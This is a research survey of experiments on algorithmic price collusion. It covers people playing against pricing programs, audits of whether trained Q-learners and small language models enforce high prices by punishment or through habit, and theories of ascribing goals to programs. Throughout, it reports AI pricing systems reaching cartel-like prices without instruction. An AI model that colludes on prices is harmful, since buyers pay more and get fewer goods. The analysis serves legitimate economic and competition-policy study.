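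Zhou and colleagues took their human benchmark from an experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which pairs of people played the same game. They conclude that the program may bring about collusion faster than a human opponent does, in about 400 rounds instead of about 800. But the opponent was not the only difference between the experiments. Friedman's players had no profit formula and only four seconds a round, and both could supply up to 6 units, whereas Zhou and colleagues capped their program at 3. In the first 50 rounds, Friedman's players supplied a median of 4.5 units each, more than the program could.

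Comparing prices also exaggerates how much the program helped the sellers. In Friedman's last 400 rounds, the median price was 107, less than a fifth of the price with the program. But the median human in those rounds earned 68.5 a round, more than Zhou's students and only slightly less than the program. Buyers spend the same total whatever the price, so cutting an already low supply saves the firms little. The difference is much larger for the buyers, who get far fewer goods for their money.

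### People facing a cooperative seller

A firm could also install a program that only tries to keep prices high, without demanding the larger share. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, tested such a program in three-seller markets with 309 participants in Düsseldorf and Bonn. Each seller chose a high or a low price. If all chose high, each earned 800 units, worth 0.80 euro. If only one chose low, that seller took the whole market and earned 1,440. Two low-priced sellers split the market and earned 720 each, and three earned 480 each. Participants played three games of 20 to 24 rounds, with new competitors in each game, and were paid for one game picked at random.

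In some markets, a program replaced one of the human sellers. It played a version of tit-for-tat. It started with the high price, then chose it with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals who had chosen it in the previous round. Normann and Sternberg did not tell participants how the program worked or what it was for. Half the participants knew whether their market contained a program, while the rest knew only that there was a 50% chance of one.

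Markets with a program had significantly higher prices overall. In the third game, when participants were unsure whether a program was present, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time with one and 22% without. When participants knew, the figures were 38% and 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling participants whether a program was present also had no significant effect. The program's strategy was more forgiving than the human sellers' play. After undercutting two high-priced rivals, human sellers switched to the high price in the next round only 29% of the time, while the program would always have done so.

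The firm that used the program gained the least from the higher prices. It earned significantly less than its human rivals because it opened every game with the high price and sold nothing whenever a rival undercut it.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) used a learned pricing rule instead of a hand-written one. The market had 60 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4 for one unit. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheapest seller made every sale, and sellers who tied for cheapest split the sales. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and the monopoly price is 4. Werner trained Q-learning programs against each other and picked one that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after a disruption. He then stopped its learning and put it into markets with people.

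The chosen program had learned a simple rule. It charges 4 if every seller charged 4 in the last round, or if every seller charged 1. After almost anything else, it charges 1. Game theorists call this type of rule win-stay, lose-shift. Werner's 313 participants played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, without knowing in advance when a game would end. They knew which firms used an algorithm and that it acted for another participant, who would receive its profits, but not that it had taught itself. Average prices over the three games were:

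| Sellers in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **People only** | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| **One program, the rest people** | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| **Two programs, one person** | – | 2.48 |
| **Programs only** | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In two-seller markets, a person and the program colluded about as well as two people. In three-seller markets, having one program alongside two people seems to have made the market more competitive, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.07). To return to high prices, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and 4 in the next, and most pairs never did. Tit-for-tat requires less coordination, which may be why Normann and Sternberg found the opposite effect.

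People who played one-on-one against Werner's program could either cooperate with it or exploit it. To exploit it, a person waits until the program charges 4 and undercuts it at 3, which earns the person 180. In the next round both charge 1 and earn 30 each, after which the program goes back to 4 and the person can undercut it again. This cycle averages 105 a round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. When one person faces two programs, exploiting them earns more than cooperating, an average of 100 a round compared with 80.

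If people were only maximising profit, they would use the cycle in the three-seller market and avoid it in the two-seller market. Werner estimates that 29% of people used it in both. 61% always cooperated in the two-seller market and 48% did in the three-seller market, even though exploiting the programs there would have earned them more. Some of these people had presumably not worked out the programs' rule, as they had at most 53 rounds to do so.

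### Paying to beat an algorithm

Ignorance is a less likely explanation for how people behaved in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used Werner's two-seller market and his program, with 300 participants who each played five games. One group set all their own prices. A second group could hand their pricing over to the program at the start of each game, and a third could take its advice or overrule it. The experimenters told the second and third groups that the program had learned on its own and aimed at its user's long-run profit. They also showed these two groups how much the program had earned in Werner's experiment and let them practise against it for 15 rounds.

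When both sellers delegated their pricing to the program, the price stayed at 4. But many people chose not to delegate, and those who faced a rival that did often undercut it. In 44 of the 127 markets with one program and one person (35%), the person used the undercutting cycle, while only 27% cooperated consistently. Sellers who delegated earned an average of 21 a round against someone who used the cycle, compared with 90 otherwise. People delegated less from game to game. By the fifth game, the average price was 2.7 where people could delegate and 3.1 where nobody could.

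Prices were lower still, at 2.2, in the group that could overrule the program. The program punishes a price cut by advising a price of 1 until both sellers have charged it in the same round. In roughly a third or more of the cases where it advised 1, people charged more, perhaps hoping to restore high prices sooner, but this prolonged the punishment.

Normann and colleagues conclude that the people who used the cycle wanted to outperform their rival. The cycle earns its user 15 less per round than cooperating would, but it leaves the rival with 105 less. According to Normann and colleagues, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found a similar readiness to exploit algorithms in other games.

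Hilbe and colleagues saw a different response. Their students gave up money to hold back a program that was taking more than its share. In Werner's experiment, people gave up money to get ahead of a program that offered them an equal split. Fairness alone doesn't explain both results. It is also unclear whom the undercutters wanted to beat. The program's profits went to the participant who had delegated to it, so the undercutters may have been competing with that person and hardly thinking about the program.

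### What people think they are playing against

People may stop cooperating with a program because they object to an unfair split, have learned how the program responds, or believe it is trying to exploit them. All three reasons can lead to the same moves. One way to isolate the effect of beliefs is to change only what participants know about the opponent while keeping its behaviour the same.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, came close to doing this with 1,847 people recruited online. Each person played ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 90 units if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 120 and the other earned nothing. A thousand units were worth one pound. After each round, the game had an 85%, 55% or 40% chance of continuing, depending on the group.

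Some participants played other people. Others played an "imitator", a program that picked a person from the human games and copied what that person had done in similar situations. A third group played an "optimizer", which Blonski and colleagues had trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which type of opponent they faced. At all three continuation probabilities, they cooperated most with people, less with the imitator, and least with the optimizer.

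The gap between people and the imitator is the more informative result, because the imitator behaved much as a person would. Participants seem to have cooperated less with it because they knew it was a machine. This doesn't necessarily mean they attributed bad intentions to it. The imitator's earnings stayed with the experimenters, so defecting against it took no money from another participant, and a considerate person might cooperate less with it for that reason alone.

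The optimizer differed from the imitator in both its description and its behaviour, so the further drop in cooperation is harder to interpret. Its opening move followed a threshold from game theory. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and *l* the loss from cooperating alone, both measured in units of the difference between joint cooperation and joint defection. The theory predicts cooperation when the probability of another round is above

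(*g* + *l*) / (1 + *g* + *l*).

Here *g* is 30/50 and *l* is 40/50, so the threshold is about 58%. A more traditional formula, *g*/(1 + *g*), gives 37.5%, but it leaves out the risk of being the only one to cooperate. The optimizer was given neither formula and was trained only for earnings. It learned to open with cooperation when the continuation probability was 85% and with defection when it was 55% or 40%.

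At the two lower probabilities, people may have cooperated less with the optimizer because it kept opening with a defection, which they had ten games to notice. That doesn't explain the result at 85%, where the optimizer opened by cooperating and people still cooperated less with it than with each other. They may have distrusted a program they knew was built to maximise its own payoff, or felt free to take advantage of it.

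Normann and Sternberg, by contrast, found no significant effect of telling people about the program, and in their markets its profits went to another participant. Perhaps people care more about whether someone loses money than about whether the opponent is a machine. But their experiment had about a sixth as many participants as Blonski and colleagues' experiment, so it could have missed a modest effect. The two games were also quite different.

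Normann and Sternberg also asked participants who were unsure whether their market had contained a program to estimate the likelihood, for a reward. The average estimate was 46% in markets with a program and 58% in all-human markets. Estimates rose with the number of rounds in which some sellers chose the high price and others the low one. Participants apparently took failed cooperation as a sign of a program, although only people could have caused it in the all-human markets.

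## Has a trained pricing algorithm learned a strategy or a habit?

A person who plays against a pricing program has to guess its rule from its moves, but researchers who train the program can stop its learning, copy it, put it in any situation and record what it does. They can therefore check whether a program that charges high prices would make a rival's price cut unprofitable, or whether it just repeats a price its training happened to settle on.

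High prices are enforced when a rival's response would make undercutting them unprofitable, and unenforced when they last only until a firm tries to undercut them. Buyers pay the same in both cases, and the price records may be identical.

### One step of Q-learning

Most of the evidence concerns Q-learning. The standard test market comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two programs sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and the cheaper product attracts more customers. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

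Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices of the last round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a table with one cell for every combination of situation and price, 3,375 in all. A cell holds an estimate of how much profit the program will earn from now on if it charges that price in that situation, with later profit counting for a little less than earlier profit. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

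new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α, the learning rate, is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, is 0.95.

Suppose that both programs charged 1.78 in the last round. If they stay there, each earns 0.322 a round, and a steady 0.322 is worth 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44 in total. Let the cell for staying at 1.78 hold exactly that, and the cell for cutting to 1.58 hold 6.45. The program picks the price with the higher estimate, so it cuts. It wins customers and earns 0.353. But the best estimate for the situation it has now reached is only 6.20, because in the past the rival has charged less after such a cut. The new entry for cutting is

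0.85 × 6.45 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.42.

This is below 6.44, so the next time both prices stand at 1.78, the program stays there. (The estimates for cutting and for the new situation are invented, while the profits follow from the market's demand formula.)

The table does not describe the rival's goals or pricing rule. The rival's reactions affect the table only through the profits that followed each price. Even so, the program has stopped cutting its price because of how the rival responds, roughly as one would expect of a strategic agent. But if a new rival responds differently, the program will not adjust unless it keeps learning.

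To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look worse. It picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. At the setting Calvano and colleagues mainly used, it still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only 2% after a million. By then it keeps revisiting the few situations that its own choices lead to. Its estimates for the other situations date mostly from when the rival was also pricing at random.

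### The finding of 2020

Calvano and colleagues let 1,000 pairs of programs learn until neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. On average, the pairs ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. The researchers then stopped the learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Afterwards, they let both programs follow their tables.

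When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next round. Both prices then climbed back to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's total profit in more than 95% of cases, by 3 to 4% on average. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern as reward and punishment, and concluded that the programs had learned to collude by trial and error, without being instructed to and without communicating.

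### When retaliation deters

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, take their definition of punishment from the theory of repeated games. A punishment strategy responds to departures from a path that the players are supposed to follow and makes those departures unprofitable. The punisher must also have a reason to carry it out. An algorithm that lowers its price after a rival does is therefore not necessarily punishing the rival. A rule can meet the conditions for punishment and still react to harmless departures, such as a price rise.

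Retaliation that deters in one game can fail in another. This is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, because a program that remembers one round faces only four situations. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners on versions of this game. Players earned 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. The researchers inferred the programs' strategies with a statistical method from experiments with people, which estimates how often players use each rule on a list of candidates.

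Some of the programs played win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that Werner's program followed in markets with people. Suppose that two such programs have been cooperating and one defects once. The defector gets 50 in that round, both programs defect and get 25 in the next, and then both cooperate again. If the reward for joint cooperation is 40, the defector gains 10 and then loses 15, so defecting is a net loss as long as the next round counts more than two-thirds as much as the present one. If the reward is 32, the defector gains 18 and loses only 7, so the same retaliation no longer deters defection.

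Kasberger and colleagues also found a previously undocumented rule, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two programs that follow it alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. Nothing enforces the cooperation, because both programs defect in the next round whether or not one of them cheated. Against this rule, a program that always defected would every second round collect 50 instead of the cooperative payoff, and would lose nothing afterwards. Trial and error can evidently produce cooperation that a rival could exploit without being punished.

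Training partners influenced which rules the programs learned. Under grim trigger, a rule people often use, a player cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Programs that learned with one fixed partner almost never learned this rule. When programs changed partners within larger groups, grim trigger became common and the alternating rule disappeared.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

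A table with 225 situations is much harder to sum up as a rule, but researchers can still test it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues, froze them, and first repeated the forced price cut. As before, the rival's price fell, in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their previous path, in 1,006. The pairs averaged 0.669 on a collusion index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, which means a price of about 1.78. Two firms that both charge this price earn about 87% of the extra monopoly profit, close to the 2020 figure.

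Next, they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This wins customers for the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a forced cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit Epivent and Lambin with discovering this. They concede that the result doesn't disprove punishment, since a punishment rule may react to every departure from the agreed price path, but they add that no documented human cartel has worked this way.

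The explanation lies partly in how two frozen programs interact. Each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating loop, which may be a single constant price. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 situations led to the same loop, so prices return to it after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained programs with programs whose tables they filled with random numbers. Random pairs returned to their old prices in 70% of trials, taking about 14 rounds, while trained pairs did so in 99%, taking about 5.

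Calvano and colleagues had already reported much the same fact. In 92% of their sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from every situation, which they took as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after any disruption. The new audit goes too far in treating this as the pivotal evidence against punishment, because a pair that always returns to the same prices can still deter price cuts. Two copies of Werner's program, for example, would return to their high price from almost anywhere and would react to almost any departure from it, yet undercutting one of them in a two-seller market earns less than cooperating. One therefore has to check whether deviating is more profitable than cooperating.

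In the audit, the one-round price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the program that cut its price gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then looked for the best deviation of any kind. They held the partner's behavior fixed, so they could compute exactly which price would earn the most in the long run in each of the 225 situations. Charging those prices raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing a best reply to each other in only one pair.

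A multi-step plan can succeed where a single price cut fails. After a forced cut, a program goes back to the prices in its own table, which may be poor choices at that point. A better planner can undercut again while the partner's price is recovering, or steer the partner into a situation where its table happens to list a high price. The three-step cycle that beats the extortion rule of Zhou and colleagues is a plan of this kind. In the audit, the programs kept their prices high because neither ever tried such a plan.

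Most programs also failed to cooperate with rivals they had not trained with. One such rival was a hand-written grim trigger, which started at a high price and would have stayed there as long as nobody undercut it. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut it within four rounds, and it never returned to the high price. Programs from different training runs did little better when paired with each other, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

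This agrees with a 2020 result from Calvano and colleagues. When they paired their programs with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly gain to about 20%. An index of 0.134 corresponds to about the same fraction. The programs were still learning, and profits recovered much of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

A one-round memory cannot explain these failures. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, in the same 225-situation format, and both punished a cheating rival as intended.

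### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. If high prices were only a failure to learn, they should also appear where punishment cannot work. So the researchers trained programs without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, and programs that gave later rounds little or no weight, which a future punishment cannot deter. Most of the extra profit vanished. With δ at 0.35 it was 16% of the monopoly gain, and the coarse grid of prices could by itself account for about 12%. (It rose again a little at even lower values, which they attribute to a side effect on learning.)

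This is good evidence that memory and later profit help produce the high prices, and the audit does not contradict it. The rival's reactions probably shaped the tables during training, even if the finished tables cannot deter a clever plan.

Calvano and colleagues also found that when they forced one program to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, its rival cut its own to about 1.54, as low as after a much bigger cut. They argue that a system merely drifting back to rest would not first move further away. But they also report that, averaged over sessions, the programs' tables contain fairly competitive prices for nearly every situation. Such tables would produce a deep dip after any disturbance, so the overshooting is consistent with either a strategy or a habit.

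Their strongest evidence is that in about half of the sessions at their main setting, the programs were in equilibrium at the prices they actually charged, meaning that each was playing a best reply to the other. The average loss from not playing a best reply was 0.2%. They conclude that even a very smart opponent would have little room to exploit the trained programs. This is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 17.5%, or with the success of Rocher and colleagues' simulated attacker against trained Q-learning programs.

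Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier check by Calvano and colleagues was narrower than their own. On their reading, it tested whether a program could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own rule, and only in situations that normal play reaches. That would miss plans that lead through unusual situations. Calvano and colleagues describe the check more broadly, as a comparison with the best replies to the rival's strategy. But they also say that they solved a system of linear equations, which suggests the narrower reading, because the equations stop being linear once the program may choose its best price in every later round.

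Training length explains another part of the gap. Most pairs in the audit trained for a fixed two million rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their choices stabilised, as in 2020, the best plan gained 10.4% instead of 17.5%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that longer training reduces the problem without removing it.

### Forced price cuts in copied markets

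Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test language models as well as Q-learners. They copy a running market, including its future random draws, and force one firm in the copy to cut its price for one round. They then compare the rival's next prices in the copy with those in the original. A firm maximizing only its current-round profit would also partly match the cut, lowering its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore check whether the rival responds more strongly than this and whether the cut is unprofitable.

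The Q-learners met both conditions. They lowered their prices by 1.30 for every 1 of the rival's cut, and the cut lost money.

Most of the language-model runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that prices far too high before training. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning. The model plays several sessions side by side, and the training makes a price more likely if the profit that followed it was above the group's average. They trained versions against different rivals and then paired each with a copy of itself. The first run against each rival gave these results, with gains and losses in units of one round's Nash profit:

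| Trained against | Price with a copy of itself | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Result for the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Itself** | 1.50 | None | Loses 0.08 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.00 | None | Gains 0.39 |
| **A cheater** | 2.00 | Matches it | Loses 0.18 |

Trained against itself, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 in all but 2 of 8,000 prices, close to the Nash equilibrium markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, the equilibrium markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the equilibrium level. The model had learned a habit. Cutting its price loses money here only because prices are already close to the competitive level, and the copy it plays against does nothing to cause the loss.

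Against tit-for-tat, the model learned to keep its price high, because the rival matched every cut a round later. In all three runs, when paired with a copy of itself, it charged 2.00, somewhat above the monopoly price, and did not respond when the copy undercut it. As Tran and Yu put it, these models had learned to be deterred but not to deter. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the models had never encountered a cut in training that they could respond to.

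The cheater charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10 to 25% in about half of the rounds. A price war, meaning a reply well below both the cheater's price and the Nash price, stops the cheater from cheating for ten rounds. Price wars would have been profitable, but the model tried them only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies per run and never learned to use them. Instead it learned to copy the cheater's last price, which was immediately profitable.

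When two copies of this model play each other, their copying can keep prices high even though neither learned to defend a high price. From a price of 2.00, a firm that cuts by 10% gains 0.395 of a round's Nash profit. In the next round it goes back up while its rival copies the cut, and it loses 0.434, only slightly more than it gained. The lower price may then pass between them for several more rounds. This copying deterred a 10% cut from high prices in only four of nine runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In three others, the copies charged the same high price and matched the cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two, prices fell to around cost or below. Even in pairs that deterred a 10% cut, cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable.

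Some of this copying may have little to do with the rival. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained versions of the model. None of them opened at 1.34 without the line, but 16 did so at least 97% of the time with it.

They also tried to teach the price war by replacing one in ten of the model's replies to a cheat with a price war and training on the result. The model learned it in all four runs, but in three of them, copies of the model used it only in circumstances like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about thirty times as much experience.

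### What observed prices can reveal

The models trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater earn almost the same profit when each is paired with a copy of itself, and nearly every price they post is 2.00. Tran and Yu also put one of each into the same market, where both again charged 2.00. When they forced the model trained against tit-for-tat to cut its price, the other model matched the cut, and the cut lost money. When they forced the model trained against the cheater to cut its price, the other model did not respond, and the cut was profitable. Only the model trained against the cheater was enforcing the price, and nobody could have known this from the prices before the cuts.

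Researchers have also inferred punishment by checking whether a firm's price tends to follow its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues used this correlation as evidence about language models. Tran and Yu found a similar correlation in a model they had told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. They also prompted language models to set prices in nine set-ups, without training or instructing them to punish. They found punishment in one, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and even that model reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

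### Why the two audits disagree about Q-learning

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners punish, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find no punishment mechanism. Their measurements do not conflict. Tran and Yu force a single price cut and then let the program return to its own table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran that test too, and the cut lost money in 92% of their pairs. Their 17.5% gain comes from a different deviation, a complete plan worked out with full knowledge of the partner's table. Tran and Yu did not test such plans. They did test a price rise, and their Q-learners cut prices after that too, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's did.

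Trained Q-learners usually deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of prices. Whether this counts as a punishment strategy depends on which deviations such a strategy must deter. In a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, no deviation can increase a player's profit, and only one of the 1,024 pairs meets that standard. Many people, including Friedman's imitating players, would probably fail it too, so calling the programs' behaviour a habit distinguishes them from people less clearly than it may seem to.

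### Rivals that were not in the training

None of the programs in the two audits had trained with people. The re-pairing results suggest that a frozen Q-learner would have trouble keeping prices high with a person, who is probably even less like its old partner than another Q-learner is. Werner's program kept prices high with people in two-seller markets, but he had picked a program that was hard to exploit, and its market had only six prices. His result shows that training can produce a rule that works with strangers, although a typical training run may not.

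People are also more likely to test a high price. Two frozen programs can sustain an unenforced price indefinitely if neither ever tries to undercut it, but many of the people who faced Werner's program did try. People would find it harder to work out the best plan because they cannot see the program's table, though some programs would take little skill to exploit. Suppose the model trained against tit-for-tat kept charging 2.00 whatever its rival did. A person who charged 1.69 would earn about 0.44 a round, while the program would earn 0.18, less than the 0.22 it would get under ordinary competition. The person would take all of the gain over ordinary competition, and buyers would still face prices above the competitive level.

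A person could also easily misread a Q-learner. Someone who raises a price to get the program to follow may see it cut its price instead, and conclude that it is hostile or wants a price war. It may only be reacting to an unfamiliar pair of prices. The language model that copies its rival would match the whole increase, so the person could lead it to higher prices.

A firm could also let its program keep learning from the person. Calvano and colleagues' re-paired programs recovered this way, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the recovery took tens of thousands of rounds. At one round an hour, 10,000 rounds take more than a year, and a human rival may well have changed strategy several times by then.

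## How should the algorithm's goal be described?

A pricing program's "goal" may mean any of four things: the reward that its training increased, the instruction in its prompt, the aim of the firm that installed it, or the goal that best predicts what it does. These can differ for the same program. Tran and Yu rewarded their small language model for profit, but it learned to price at 0.50 above its cost, even where that earned very little. The prompt is also an unreliable guide, since most of their trained versions opened at a reference price that the prompt only mentioned.

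Zhou and colleagues neither trained nor prompted their extortion program, so it has no reward or instruction. They call one stage of their set-up "self-training", but it only calculates settings such as the limit on *k*, the ratio between the two sides' gains. Their own aim was to show that a program could get a human rival to collude, not to make a profit. A shop that installed the same program would presumably want money, but the program would behave in exactly the same way. The remaining way to describe the program's goal is to find which goal, if any, best predicts its behaviour.

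### Does the extortion program want profit?

Suppose a student supplies 0.1 in every round, whatever the program does. A seller that wanted profit would then have no reaction to fear and would supply much more than the program, which would stay near 0.11 for ever. The same thing happens when the student sticks to other quantities below 3:

| Student always supplies | Program supplies | Program earns | A profit-seeker would supply | A profit-seeker would earn |
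|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.11 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 109.1 |
| **1** | 1.11 | 62.0 | 2.46 | 70.7 |
| **2** | 2.13 | 50.6 | 2.90 | 52.0 |
| **3** | 3.00 | 40.0 | 3.00 | 40.0 |

The description "It wants profit" correctly predicts the program's behavior only in the last row, at the Nash equilibrium. An observer who had seen only competitive play could not tell that the description was wrong.

Many sellers are far-sighted and hold back because they expect retaliation, and restraint was profitable against Zhou's real students. But a seller that wanted profit would change its behaviour once it found out that this student never retaliates. The program cannot find this out, because its only input is the student's last quantity.

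"It wants 1.296 times its rival's gain" does much better, and predicts every quantity in the table. But so does the equation. Solved for the program's quantity, with *x* as the student's last quantity, it reads

½ [(*k* − 1)*x* + 3*k* + 9 − √((*k* + 1)²*x*² + 6(*k* − 5)(*k* + 1)*x* + 9(*k* + 3)²)].

The goal is easier to remember than this formula but describes the program less accurately. Against a student who repeats the three-step cycle that beats the rule, the program ends up with the smaller gain. A seller that cared about the ratio would notice that it was losing and try something else, but the program keeps following the same rule. An accurate description would be that the program wants the quantity that would give it 1.296 times its rival's gain if the rival repeated its last choice, but this only restates the formula in words.

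### Stones, thermostats and Go

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether such a goal is real or only a manner of speaking. Daniel Dennett gave an influential answer based on the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The most relevant alternative here is the physical stance, which means predicting it from its construction and the laws of physics. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system.

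An obvious objection is that this definition gives a thermostat beliefs. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, yet few people think it believes anything. Dennett accepts that the thermostat meets his definition, which requires nothing further to happen inside it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) report in *Agents and Devices* that he describes it as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. His reply is easier to accept if we take the word "voluminously" seriously, because the stance yields one prediction about a thermostat and an enormous number about a person. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks that having a belief is more than being predictable in a certain way.

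Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe mechanically. Newton's laws give its path directly, while someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe by its goal. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would have to list a vast number of seemingly arbitrary weights.

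The Go example matters for pricing because the network is purely reactive, just like a Q-learner's finished table. It shows that a program can lack any foresight during play and still be easiest to predict from its goal. The extortion program is closer to the thermostat, because a description of its mechanism is hardly longer than a description of the goal one might ascribe to it.

### Scoring a goal against a mechanism

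Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They start from a record of what a system observed and did, and consider two families of explanation. A "device" is a rule that goes straight from observations to the next move. An "agent" is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually makes the best move towards it and sometimes slips. Each family gives the recorded moves a certain probability, averaged over all its members. If this probability is *A* for the agents and *D* for the devices, and the two families were equally likely at the start, then the probability that the system is an agent is

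*A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it, but that still allowed more than 200 trillion rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The triangle could count as an agent even when it was inefficient. On one trip to the blue balloon it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and the goal still explained its path better than any simple reaction did.

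In another trial the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation favoured the device explanation. Avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals, although Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to do so. The verdict therefore depends on which goals the observer includes. Zhou's program would look like a device if profit were the only candidate goal, but the device and agent explanations would score about the same if the fixed ratio were also on the list.

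Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make the more basic criticism that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. The method can also struggle when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a description of those behaviours is already so short that a description in terms of goals can't be much shorter.

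### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if the consequences of its actions changed. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

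They illustrate the test with a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The experimenters can move the cheese to the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts going left, its choice depended on where the cheese was. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, it should start choosing the side opposite the cheese. They can also make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that reaching a particular side was only a means of getting cheese.

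The last step could help distinguish a pricing system whose goal is market share from one that pursues share only for profit. An investigator would have to stop share from affecting profit, then see whether the system still adjusted to changes in what determined its share. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model of the market. If the model left out profit, the test would identify market share as the goal.

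By this standard, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They likewise count the process that trains a program as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. A policy that has stopped learning generally doesn't qualify by itself.

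Extortion rules also fail the test, even those that enforce their ratio far more reliably than Zhou's program does. Suppose that in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, the payment for joint cooperation had risen from 0.30 to 0.40 euro. Against a human who always cooperated, the strongest program would then have gained about 2.2 times as much as the human instead of three times. The program would have done nothing to restore the ratio, although whoever wrote the rule could have recalculated its probabilities in a minute.

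Much the same is true of Zhou's program. The limit on *k* depended on the payoffs, so a different market would have led to a different limit. The program and its designers together therefore adapt to the consequences, although the program alone does not. "It wants profit" may describe a firm well if the firm picked the highest *k* it thought a rival would tolerate, even though anyone who described the installed program that way would mispredict what it does.

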